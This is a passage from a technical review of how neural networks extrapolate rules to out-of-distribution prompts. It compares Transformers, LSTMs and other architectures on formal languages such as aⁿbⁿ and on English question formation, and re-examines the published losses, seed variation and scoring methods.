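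This fits the idea that the loss constrains models less where data are scarce. It isn't a direct test, though, because Fehlauer and colleagues sorted their results by the frequency of the token to predict, and a rare token can follow a common prompt. They also found that the larger models slowly converged again late in training, while the smallest never did. Larger models may therefore differ less from seed to seed than the 410-million-parameter figure suggests.

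### Similar outputs, different representations

Networks with a small divergence can also differ in much of their internal organisation, and their answers to a prompt like bbaab depend on that organisation.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that have a vector for each context and each possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of its vector and the context's vector. It was already known that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their context vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal. For every ε > 0, there are two networks whose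 distributions have a divergence of at most ε, but whose context vectors are far from being linear transformations of each other.

Their construction shuffles the token vectors and moves each cluster of context vectors along with its token, so that the clusters have different neighbours. Each context vector is still closest in direction to the same token's vector. Lengthening the token vectors then pushes the probability of that token towards 1 in both networks, so the divergence between them goes to zero, while their clusters remain arranged just as differently. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while their measure of dissimilarity stayed above 0.999 out of 1.

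Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier more than once on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using two-dimensional vectors. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. However, the divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so they illustrate the shuffling but are not close in the theorem's sense.

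Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does limit how much two networks' representations can differ. It compares the log-probabilities that the networks give to nearly all labels, including very unlikely ones. In a toy classification task, wider networks were closer under this distance and had more similar representations. Ordinary training does not target this distance. If a token has a true probability of one in a million and a network gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 7 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the divergence for that context.

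## Can trained networks with the same test loss behave in opposite ways?

The constructions so far prove that models with nearly equal test loss can treat a prompt like bbaab differently. Reizinger and colleagues also found this in trained networks. They trained one small Transformer design on aⁿbⁿ in three ways and reached almost the same test loss each time. On prompts that break R2, one version never obeyed R1, and another obeyed it 83 per cent of the time.

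### One network, three kinds of training

The Transformer has five layers and represents each token by ten numbers. Each run trains it on all 128 strings of the language up to length 256, for 50,000 passes. Reizinger and colleagues then gave each trained network the 251 OOD prompts of length 8, had it generate tokens until the text reached a cutoff of 300, and counted how often the finished string obeyed R1.

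In the ordinary runs, the network only minimised its loss on the 128 strings. The other two versions added a term to this loss. For the adversarial version, Reizinger and colleagues generated strings outside the language with one more of one letter than of the other. They treated the first eight letters as a prompt and added the loss on the remaining letters, so the network learned to continue such a prompt but not to produce one. The oracle version differs only in its completions, which balance the whole string.

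| Training | Test loss (nats per token) | Mean R1 accuracy | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (20 seeds) | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% and 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% and 100% |

The test uses every string of length 8, so any OOD prompt in the added data is also a test prompt, and the oracle score therefore doesn't measure extrapolation. Even with this overlap, the worst oracle run broke R1 on more than a third of the prompts.

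A network can reach an accuracy of zero without counting letters. The test prompts have eight letters, so a network that always completes them with an odd number of letters produces a string of odd length, which can't contain equally many a's and b's. All the strings added in adversarial training have odd length, because one letter outnumbers the other by one.

The zero-probability argument concerns distributions in general. It doesn't rule out that changing a real network's answers to OOD prompts would worsen its predictions on the training language, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. These two versions show that, for this design, the change worsened those predictions only slightly, if at all.

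### How equal are the losses?

Reizinger and colleagues write that all three versions reach the same, minimal test loss. We can check this against the true minimum.

The 128 strings are equally likely, so the entropy of the source is log 128, or 4.85 nats per string. The published losses are averages per token. The longest string has 256 letters and an end marker, which makes 257 predictions, and the training program fills up shorter strings to the same length with a padding token. A perfect model predicts padding with certainty, so padding adds nothing to the loss but does increase the number of tokens in the average. The minimum is then

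log(128) / 257 ≈ 0.0189 nats per token

Without padding, the strings have 130 tokens on average and the minimum loss would be about 0.037. All three published losses are below that, so they must include padding. Mészáros and colleagues, whose code builds on the same training program, say that their losses include it.

All three versions are therefore near the minimum but not at it. Multiplying the excess per-token loss by 257 converts it to nats per string, which gives about 0.67 for the ordinary runs, 0.88 for the adversarial ones and 0.26 for the oracle. These gaps are larger than they look per token. A network that gave about half of its probability to strings outside the language and was otherwise perfect would have an excess of about 0.67 nats. The real errors may be of a different kind, for example in how often the network switches from a's to b's at each point.

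The losses also aren't quite equal. The ordinary and adversarial runs differ by 0.0008, which is less than the standard deviation of the ordinary runs, 0.0011. The oracle runs are closer to the minimum than either. A sceptic could point out that the version with the lowest loss also follows R1 best, and the version with the highest loss follows it worst.

The recurrent networks that Mészáros and colleagues trained on the same language count against this reading. Their LSTMs reached a loss of 0.019, which is the minimum to three decimal places and leaves an excess of at most 0.16 nats per string. Across five seeds, their R1 accuracy averaged 37.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 20.9 points. For the xLSTM, a newer variant, the loss was the same and the standard deviation was 25.2 points. So networks much closer to the minimum still differ widely in how often they follow R1. (Mészáros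 and colleagues report the lowest loss and the highest accuracy of each run, so the two figures may come from different moments in training.)

### What ordinary training produces

One objection to the three-way comparison is that two of the versions were trained on extra data. It's no surprise that a network leaves strings unbalanced after learning to do so from examples. The adversarial and oracle runs show what this network can do at a given loss, but only the ordinary runs show what training on the language itself leads to.

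The ordinary runs also differ, even without extra data. The worst seed followed R1 on 33.9 per cent of the prompts and the best on 62.9 per cent. All 20 networks were trained on the same 128 strings, and the order of the strings can hardly have mattered, because the batch size is also 128 and each training step can use the whole set. The remaining sources of variation are the initial parameters and dropout, which switches off a randomly chosen tenth of the units at each step.

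Chance is a poor baseline for these scores. Reizinger and colleagues set it at zero, based on untrained networks, although random tokens would score 15 per cent. Simple fixed behaviours are more informative baselines, and we can calculate their scores from the published set-up. Of the 251 prompts, 69 are already balanced, 89 have too many a's and 93 have too many b's.

| Behaviour | Prompts on which it obeys R1 | Score |
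|---|---|---|
| Add one letter, then stop | none | 0% |
| Stop at once | the 69 balanced ones | 27.5% |
| Program B, which only ever adds b's | those 69 and the 89 with too many a's | 62.9% |
| Program A, which adds whichever letter is short | all 251 | 100% |

Mészáros and colleagues also trained a linear model, which provides a check on the second row. The model is too weak to learn the language and always predicts the end marker. It scored exactly 27.5 per cent with every seed.

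Every ordinary Transformer did better than stopping at once, though the worst obeyed R1 on only 16 more prompts. The best seed has the same score as program B, so it may have learned B, which is a plausible thing to learn from strings in which b's always come last. However, a network could get 158 prompts right in many other ways. For example, it could balance all 93 prompts with too many b's and 65 of the others, which would be quite unlike B. The best seed is also an outlier, about four standard deviations above the mean. Reizinger and colleagues report only the totals. A list of the prompts that each network completes correctly would show whether the best seed behaves like B.

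The 20 ordinary runs behaved differently from one another but not in opposite ways, since none came close to 0 or 100 per cent. A clear case of opposite behaviour without added data comes from a different task.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Each of the million training strings either has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that nest properly, or has unequal numbers, so counting the parentheses and checking their nesting give the same label. The OOD test strings, such as )(, have equal numbers but don't nest properly. A network that learned to count should label them true, while one that learned to check nesting should label them false.

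All 270 networks labelled at least 99 per cent of new strings from the training distribution correctly. On the OOD strings, many of the networks fell into two groups, one labelling almost all the strings true and the other labelling most of them false. The networks differed in their seeds, number of layers, number of attention heads and strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Li and colleagues report that seeds affected the results too, and that networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. They found the same kind of split in 79 autoregressive Transformers that turn English statements into questions, all with perfect accuracy on the training distribution.

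Li and colleagues matched their networks on accuracy, which is a coarser measure than loss because two networks can label every string correctly with different degrees of confidence. Their result is therefore strong evidence that in-distribution success doesn't determine which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that the same is true of networks whose losses are equal to several decimal places.

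### Prompts that contain mistakes

People type prompts with mistakes in them, so a prompt like bbaab is less contrived than it may seem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how networks trained on a formal language handle such prompts, and whether training on some faulty strings helps.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on languages much harder than aⁿbⁿ. Each grammar starts from one root symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, level by level, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. Typical strings have 200 to 300 digits, and even someone who knows the rules needs a fairly elaborate algorithm to decide whether a string is valid. The networks were the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. Given the first 50 digits of a valid string, most networks nearly always completed it correctly.

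Then Allen-Zhu and Li corrupted the opening digits, giving each a 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a random digit. They counted a completion as correct if it fitted the original digits. A network trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Training on corrupted strings raised that rate considerably.

| Errors in the training strings | Accuracy after a corrupted opening |
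|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Random digits, 15% chance each | 79% |
| Random symbols one level above the digits, 10% chance each | 82% |
| Symbols one level above the digits, swapped by a fixed rule, 5% chance each | 60% |

In the second row, the training errors are the same kind as the test errors, so the corrupted openings are in-distribution prompts. The last two rows are more interesting because those networks trained on a different kind of error and still did far better than the network trained on clean data.

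It made little difference whether all of the training strings contained errors or only a tenth. A tenth is still roughly two million strings, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors with a probability of one in a billion would help. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each model only once. Results on aⁿbⁿ vary a lot between seeds, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but three separate models trained with errors each beat the one trained on clean data by at least 30 points.

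These accuracies depend on how the program picks each token. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained them at a low temperature, which makes sampling favour the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, where the program samples from the network's own probabilities, the networks trained on errors always made further mistakes after a corrupted opening but mostly completed the string correctly after a clean one. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch.

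A network that fits its source should do this. Suppose each digit of a faulty training string has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which is the effective rate if a random replacement equals the original a third of the time. Mistakes in the opening then indicate a faulty string, and the chance of writing another 200 digits without a mistake is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. But the correct digit is still the most probable at each step, so sampling at a low temperature removes most of the errors.

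Later work on faulty training data has often measured loss on clean test text, which reveals little about what a model does after a faulty prompt. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), the loss of GPT-2 models on this text rose only slightly as the share of incorrect training data grew. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) also uses loss on clean held-out text as its main measure and describes this as standard practice.

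*Broken Tokens?* (2025) comes closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, using full-sized language models. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given word the same way every time. When text is instead cut into single characters, the words are familiar but the token sequence is one that rarely occurred in training. Versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 that had only been through pretraining could not continue such text sensibly. They gained this ability with supervised fine-tuning, the next stage of training, in which the model learns from example instructions and answers.

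Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, alter prompts during use as well as training. Before each prediction, their program changes the text so far, for instance by inserting synonyms of some words at random places, and the model predicts the next token from the changed version. They report better predictions on text outside the training support, in both synthetic and real language. They prove that the resulting models extrapolate perfectly if the original class of models already does, or if the alterations are suitably chosen.

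The difficulty returns with the second condition. Adding a synonym to an English sentence rarely changes what should come next, so the altered and unaltered text can share a continuation. In aⁿbⁿ, inserting one letter into bbaab changes how many letters the string still needs. A suitable alteration for this language would have to preserve the difference between the number of a's and the number of b's, and choosing one requires deciding beforehand that R1 is the rule to keep.

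## Which architectures extrapolate rules best?

Networks with the same architecture vary a lot from seed to seed, so a fair comparison between architectures needs many runs on several languages. In the broadest comparison so far, Mészáros and colleagues trained five architectures on six formal languages and found no overall winner. The Transformer did best or nearly best on the four languages that involve matching letters or brackets, while the LSTM did best on the two that require telling even numbers from odd ones. How much to trust this ranking depends a good deal on how they scored the completions.

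### Six languages and five architectures

Each language consists of the strings that satisfy two rules, R1 and R2. The OOD prompts break R2, but a completion can still satisfy R1. In the first row, α stands for any string with an even number of a's.

| Language | Chomsky class | R1 | R2 | An OOD prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bα | regular | even number of a's | starts with b | abaa |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | regular | even number of a's | b's before a's | abba |
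| aⁿbⁿ | context-free | as many a's as b's | a's before b's | bbaab |
| Nested brackets | context-free | square brackets pair up and nest | round brackets pair up and nest | )[() |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | context-sensitive | equally many a's, b's and c's | a's before b's before c's | cabca |
| Paired brackets | context-sensitive | square brackets pair up | round brackets pair up | )[() |

The last language drops the requirement that brackets nest, so a pair of square brackets may cross a pair of round ones. The training sets contained 15,000 strings for each regular language, 512 for nested brackets, and every string up to length 256 for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

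The simplest of the five architectures is a linear model, a single weight matrix used as a baseline. The LSTM keeps its running memory in a cell. Mamba, a state-space model, also carries a running state, with learned gates controlling how much of each token enters it. The Transformer instead uses attention to access all earlier tokens directly at every step. The xLSTM extends the LSTM with a matrix-valued memory and combines two kinds of layer. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) notes that the xLSTM's designers intended one kind, the sLSTM layer, to let the whole model recognise regular languages.

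### What the networks scored

The first table gives the average percentage of OOD prompts that each architecture completed in line with R1. The column for random tokens gives the score a model would get by assigning every token the same probability.

| Language | Random tokens | Linear | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bα | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
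| bⁿa²ᵐ | 50.0 | 51.3 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 | 100 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.4 | 27.5 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 43.8 |
| Nested brackets | 12.7 | 0 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 98.0 | 68.9 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3 | 0 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Paired brackets | 12.7 | 0 | 100 | 68.4 | 98.0 | 76.7 |

The second gives the test loss in nats per token, padding included.

| Language | Linear | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
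| bα | 4.553 | 0.276 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.284 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | 1.927 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 2.553 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Nested brackets | 6.145 | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 2.657 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Paired brackets | 4.013 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.671 |

The scores of 98 per cent on brackets and 18.7 per cent on aⁿbⁿcⁿ come from tasks of different difficulty. Every OOD prompt in the bracket languages starts with a stray closing bracket and an opening square bracket, followed by six symbols that obey both rules. To satisfy R1, a network only has to close that square bracket, which it also has to do after in-distribution prompts. In aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the prompts are arbitrary five-letter strings, and the network must make the counts of a, b and c equal. The Transformer scores highest on this task, but it fails on more than four prompts out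 of five.

Some of the leads are also small compared with the variation between seeds. If each average comes from five runs, as Mészáros and colleagues state, the Transformer's 22-point lead over the xLSTM on aⁿbⁿ is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which chance could easily produce. Its 36-point lead over Mamba is nearly five times the standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. The LSTM's 42-point lead over the Transformer on bα is about 1.9 times the standard error.

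At least one of the reported averages must come from more than five runs. On bⁿa²ᵐ, the Transformer averages 6.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, but five non-negative scores with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 15. Reaching 21.4 with that average takes at least eleven runs. Mészáros and colleagues mention that they sometimes ran more than five seeds, but don't say which averages include the extra runs.

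### A loss that hides a missing rule

The LSTM and the Transformer have almost the same loss on bα, 0.276 and 0.277. Yet on prompts from the language itself, the LSTM satisfies R1 in 92.6 per cent of cases and the Transformer in 39.3 per cent. This seems to contradict the earlier result that a model with minimal test loss matches the source after every prompt the source can produce.

This is because the loss barely depends on whether a network obeys R1. Suppose that the letters after the opening b are random apart from R1, and that a network ignores R1 but is otherwise perfect. It then gives half of its probability to strings with an odd number of a's, which adds −log(1 − 1/2), or 0.69 nats, to its loss per string. Averaged over the 257 tokens of a padded string, this is 0.0027 nats per token. The LSTM's loss on this language has a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs, so a network could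 ignore one of the language's two rules entirely without a noticeable change in its loss. Mamba has the lowest loss on bα but obeys R1 on only 63.4 per cent of in-distribution prompts.

The same holds for bⁿa²ᵐ, where ignoring R1 would again raise the loss by about 0.0027 nats per token. The Transformer has a loss 0.002 higher than the LSTM's and obeys R1 on 15.8 per cent of in-distribution prompts, compared with 100 per cent for the LSTM.

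Rule extrapolation concerns prompts like bbaab, after which even an exact test loss would not determine a model's behaviour. On the regular languages, the loss does determine whether a model obeys R1 after valid prompts, but the published figures aren't precise enough to show it. Most of the Transformer's runs on these two languages hadn't learned R1, so its low OOD scores there are poor evidence about extrapolation.

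### Is parity the reason?

Both regular languages require a network to track the parity of the a's (whether their number is even or odd). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is why the Transformer does badly on them, since earlier work found that Transformers struggle with parity.

Later evidence supports their general point. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether a string belongs to a language, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and up to 500 for testing. The table gives average accuracy for five of their 18 languages, where guessing would score about 50%. A simple RNN is a recurrent network without the LSTM's memory cell.

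| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: odd number of 1s | 56 | 71 | 90 |
| Even Pairs: first and last symbol are equal | 99 | 60 | 83 |
| First: starts with 1 | 98 | 80 | 94 |
| Majority: more 1s than 0s | 97 | 90 | 95 |
| Nested brackets, two types, depth at most 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 |

The best of 40 Transformers reached only 60 per cent on parity, while the best recurrent networks were perfect. But the Transformer was the best of the three on Even Pairs and First, which are also regular languages, so its difficulty with parity does not extend to the whole class. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, argue more generally that the Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to what Transformers find hard, because every level contains languages that Transformers can't recognise. The researchers prefer a classification based on C-RASP, a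 small programming language in which every program can be turned into a Transformer. C-RASP can express paired brackets, which are context-sensitive, but not nested brackets of two types, which are context-free.

Parity is hard because of its sensitivity, the number of positions at which changing one symbol changes the answer. In a string of eight letters, each a or b, changing any letter changes whether the number of a's is even, so all 256 strings have the maximum sensitivity of 8. By contrast, when the task is to decide whether a string has as many a's as b's, no single change affects the answer for 74 of the 256 strings, and the proportion of such strings grows with length.

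Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that a randomly initialised Transformer almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings once inputs are long enough. Parity has none, so the parameter settings that compute it have zero volume and random initialisation almost surely doesn't produce them. The proof covers only initialisation, so it doesn't rule out that training could move the parameters towards those settings. But in their experiments, the bias towards low-sensitivity functions persisted after training, while Transformers reliably learned majority.

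Transformers can represent parity, so a lack of expressive power doesn't explain their difficulty with it. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer is too few and construct a four-layer Transformer that computes parity under realistic assumptions, including that each position attends only to earlier ones. The network Mészáros and colleagues settled on has seven layers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a matching split in trained networks. On a test set of longer inputs, Transformers stayed above 96 per cent in every version of a majority task but fell to between 82 and 86 per cent in three of the six versions of a parity task.

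Difficulty with parity alone doesn't explain the scores on the regular languages. A network that finished its strings but couldn't tell odd from even would obey R1 about half the time, but the Transformer obeyed it only 6.7 per cent of the time on bⁿa²ᵐ. On in-distribution prompts it obeyed R2 only 18.2 per cent of the time, although a network that kept adding a's to a valid prompt would never break R2. The most likely explanation is that most runs never produced an end marker before the 300-token cutoff, and that Mészáros and colleagues counted such completions as failures.

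The comparison between bⁿa²ᵐ and aⁿbⁿ partly reflects how long a network has to keep count. The LSTM's loss on bⁿa²ᵐ is about 9.5 nats per string, close to the 9.7 of a uniform distribution over all 16,256 strings up to length 256. The training strings must therefore be spread fairly evenly over these possibilities, so after an eight-letter prompt another a is far more probable than the end. Greedy decoding should keep adding a's until the string is nearly 256 letters long, and the parity of the number of a's matters only at that point. A network unsure of the parity splits its probability between stopping and adding an a, so the end marker may never be the most probable next symbol. On aⁿbⁿ, the test prompts need at most eight more letters.

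### How the scoring affects the ranking

Mészáros and colleagues evaluated each network repeatedly during training and reported its highest accuracy on each rule, because accuracy could vary widely between points with almost the same loss. This method overstates typical accuracy and favours architectures whose scores fluctuate more. Finding the best point also requires testing on the OOD prompts, so a developer who trains on aⁿbⁿ alone would have no way to know when to stop.

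On aⁿbⁿ, a Transformer of similar design averaged only 43.7 per cent over the 20 ordinary runs of Reizinger and colleagues, about the same as the xLSTM's 43.8 and well below the Transformer's 65.7 in the table. The two Transformers differ in depth (five layers against seven), and the scoring may differ too. The 22-point gap between these two averages, both from the same group, is larger than the gap between the Transformer and the xLSTM in the six-language comparison.

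Random tokens are too weak a baseline for the other architectures. Mamba's 29.6 per cent on aⁿbⁿ is almost twice the chance score, but barely above the 27.5 per cent that a program would score by stopping immediately. The Transformer's average is only just above the 62.9 per cent for a program that never adds an a. All the architectures obeyed R2 within their own completions, since none wrote an a after a b of its own, whatever the prompt.

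Mészáros and colleagues found that the LSTM does best when outputs are sampled, though not when they are decoded greedily. The losses are consistent with this. On aⁿbⁿ, the LSTM is within 0.16 nats per string of the minimum, while the Transformer's loss of 0.022 nats per token is about 0.8 nats per string above it. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the minimum is log(85)/256, or 0.0174 nats per token. The LSTM, Mamba and xLSTM match it to three decimal places, but the Transformer is about 1.7 nats per string above it. Such errors don't affect greedy decoding as long as the right token remains the most probable, but sampling can still pick a wrong token.

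Leaving aside the linear model, which learned neither language, the Transformer extrapolates best on these two languages but also fits them worst. The table therefore can't show how it would extrapolate at the same loss as the others. It might extrapolate less well if it fitted the languages more closely, or its higher loss might be unrelated to its behaviour on OOD prompts.

The ranking under greedy decoding held when the training set-up changed. Mészáros and colleagues tried three learning rates and two optimisers on every language except paired brackets, leaving out the xLSTM. With the best setting for each architecture, the LSTM still led on the regular languages and the Transformer on the others. Changing the number of layers and attention heads did not meaningfully improve the Transformer on the regular languages. They did not vary the type of attention or the positional encoding, and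 acknowledge that either might matter.

### Fourteen people

Mészáros and colleagues also ran an online questionnaire with 14 participants to see how people would complete OOD prompts. Each participant saw three complete strings from a language and then finished a few OOD prompts "as you see fit", with the option of leaving a prompt as it was. For aⁿbⁿ, the examples were aabb, aaabbb and aaaaaabbbbbb, and the prompts included baa and bba.

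| Language | People, R1 | People, R2 within the completion | Best network, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bα | 65.4% | 60.5% | 86.2% (LSTM) |
| aⁿbⁿ | 41.5% | 62.3% | 65.7% (Transformer) |

Mészáros and colleagues stress that the study only gives a sense of human performance. The prompts don't allow a more precise measurement. For bα, they were aba, abba, abaaba, abab and aaba. Four of the five already contain an even number of a's, so someone who left every prompt unchanged would have scored 80 per cent on R1, more than the participants did. Three examples also fit many rules. All three for bα end in a, for instance, so a participant who noticed this might reasonably have added an a to abab, which breaks R1.

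On aⁿbⁿ, people's completions obeyed R2 more often than R1, so they apparently noticed the order of the letters more than the matching counts. The networks show the same tendency more strongly. The participants extrapolated the rules less than one would expect if this were simply what a sensible reader does with such strings.

### Other comparisons since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-language comparison. In related work, Butoi and colleagues tested longer strings rather than strings that break a rule. Their LSTMs beat their Transformers on nested brackets, the reverse of the result above for OOD prompts.

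In *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (2025), networks must infer from a prompt which of eight hypotheses applies. Transformers and Mamba had perfect accuracy on the kinds of hypotheses they had trained on and reached about 80 to 90 per cent on new kinds, with Mamba slightly ahead. The LSTM and the GRU, a simpler recurrent network, stayed at chance (12.5 per cent). We can infer little about how they extrapolate because, like the Transformer on parity, they never learned the task.

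Li and colleagues come closest to testing extrapolation across architectures. They trained 270 Transformers and a set of LSTMs on the same strings of parentheses. On the OOD strings, where counting and checking the nesting give different labels, about a quarter of the Transformers always followed the counting rule. None of the LSTMs did, and each rejected more than 60 per cent of these strings, as the nesting rule requires. The LSTMs were larger, with around 250,000 parameters against 53,000 to 153,000 for the Transformers, so size may account for part of the difference.

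## When the data fit two rules, which one does a network learn?

The strings of parentheses that Li and colleagues used fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule, and different networks learned different rules. English has the same kind of ambiguity, and researchers have used it to test thousands of neural networks. They found that training data can make a network more likely to learn one of two rules even when no training example distinguishes them. Networks that differ only in their random seed can also learn opposite rules.

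### Turning statements into questions

To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. When a statement contains two auxiliaries, the linear rule is to move the first one, and the hierarchical rule is to move the one that belongs to the main verb. Only the hierarchical rule always gives correct English, but the two rules agree on most sentences. Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, because they learn this one despite rarely hearing a sentence on which the two rules differ. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

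McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, turned the argument into an experiment on neural networks. They generated simple statements from a small grammar and put a marker after each one, which meant either "copy this" or "make this a question". Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared with the copying marker but never with the question marker. These are the only statements in the grammar on which the two rules disagree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, who later used the same task, give these examples:

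| Statement | Question under the linear rule | Question under the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training: My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| Test: My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The test statement and the question marker can both occur in training, but the marker never follows a statement of this kind. The prompt is therefore out-of-distribution, as bbaab is for aⁿbⁿ. After bbaab only R1 can still hold, but here a network could follow either rule, though not both.

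McCoy and colleagues trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. Even the best design wrote only about 13 per cent of the test questions without a mistake, so they scored the first word alone, which is enough to tell the rules apart. Only the GRU with attention strongly tended to choose the main auxiliary. Most LSTMs with attention chose the first auxiliary, but one of the 100 chose the main one almost every time.

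One version of the language used auxiliaries such as "can" and "will", which never change, and the other used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject. All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when trained on the version with agreement. Agreement ties each auxiliary to its own subject, even when a relative clause stands between them. This apparently made the hierarchical rule easier to learn, although agreement doesn't determine which auxiliary to move in a question.

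In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the same researchers trained more than 3,500 networks and found that details with no obvious connection to grammar could reverse the choice. One such detail is the type of attention, the mechanism that lets a network use the statement while it writes the question. Location-based attention selects positions in the statement without using the words there, while content-based attention uses the words to make the selection. The table gives the median percentage, over 100 seeds, of test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

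| Recurrent network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | did not learn the task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Individual networks varied widely around these medians. Simple RNNs with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17 to 90 per cent. McCoy and colleagues also used a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present. Only networks that were given the correct syntax tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

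### What the network has to predict

These recurrent networks learned to turn a statement into a question, so their loss covered only the question. A language model also has to predict the statement. For "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, it predicts 21 tokens instead of 10, counting punctuation and the marker.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether the training objective affects which rule a network learns. They trained Transformers on five tasks, including question formation in English and German, with up to five objectives for each task. The objectives were language modelling, writing the output with a separate decoder, writing it with a single network whose loss is computed only on the output, choosing the right auxiliary from a list, and filling in blanks. Nearly all the networks had close to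 perfect accuracy on the training distribution, but only language modelling led consistently to the hierarchical rule on every task. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule on English questions when it had to predict every token, but not when it predicted only the question.

On English questions, the language models averaged about 75 per cent over five seeds. The best result from any other objective, across many network sizes, was 60 per cent, from a 12-layer network whose loss excluded the input. Three of that network's five seeds scored perfectly, so the other two must have scored close to zero. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure helps a network predict the whole sentence, and that a network that has learned it for this purpose can also use it to choose the auxiliary.

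But Transformers don't learn the hierarchical rule straight away. In 50 runs on the original data, Qin and colleagues found that every network scored 0 per cent on the test sentences when its training loss had converged, as the linear rule predicts. Accuracy rose only later, and in many runs it swung up and down. Murty and colleagues had already named this late switch structural grokking in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). Grokking is an older term for when a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. Earlier studies that found only the linear rule in Transformers had used other objectives, and Qin and colleagues add that those studies may have stopped training too soon.

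### Copied sentences can tilt the choice

Qin and colleagues then changed the half of the training data that the network only had to copy. They distinguished two kinds of sentence. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a relative clause interrupts the main clause. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in the example with the waiting dogs. They left the questions unchanged, so every question still fitted both rules in every version of the data.

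All the networks scored 100 per cent on new questions like those in training. On the test sentences, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the linear rule scores 0 per cent. Picking one of the four auxiliaries at random would score 25 per cent.

| Sentences to copy | Result on the test sentences, 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| None | no network learned the hierarchical rule |
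| Only right-branching | about 25%, neither rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | stable runs near 0% or near 100% |
| Only centre-embedded | mostly the hierarchical rule |

In the second row, the training data contain no relative clauses on subjects, so the test sentence is unfamiliar even as a statement, which probably explains why the network guesses. Including one per cent centre-embedded sentences in the training data makes such statements familiar, but the network still follows the linear rule.

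Centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical rule for much the same reason as agreement does. To predict whether "do" or "does" follows a relative clause, a network has to connect the auxiliary with a subject several words back. The distance varies from sentence to sentence, so sequences of neighbouring words are a poor guide. The copied sentences therefore contain evidence about the structure of English, but none about which auxiliary a question should begin with.

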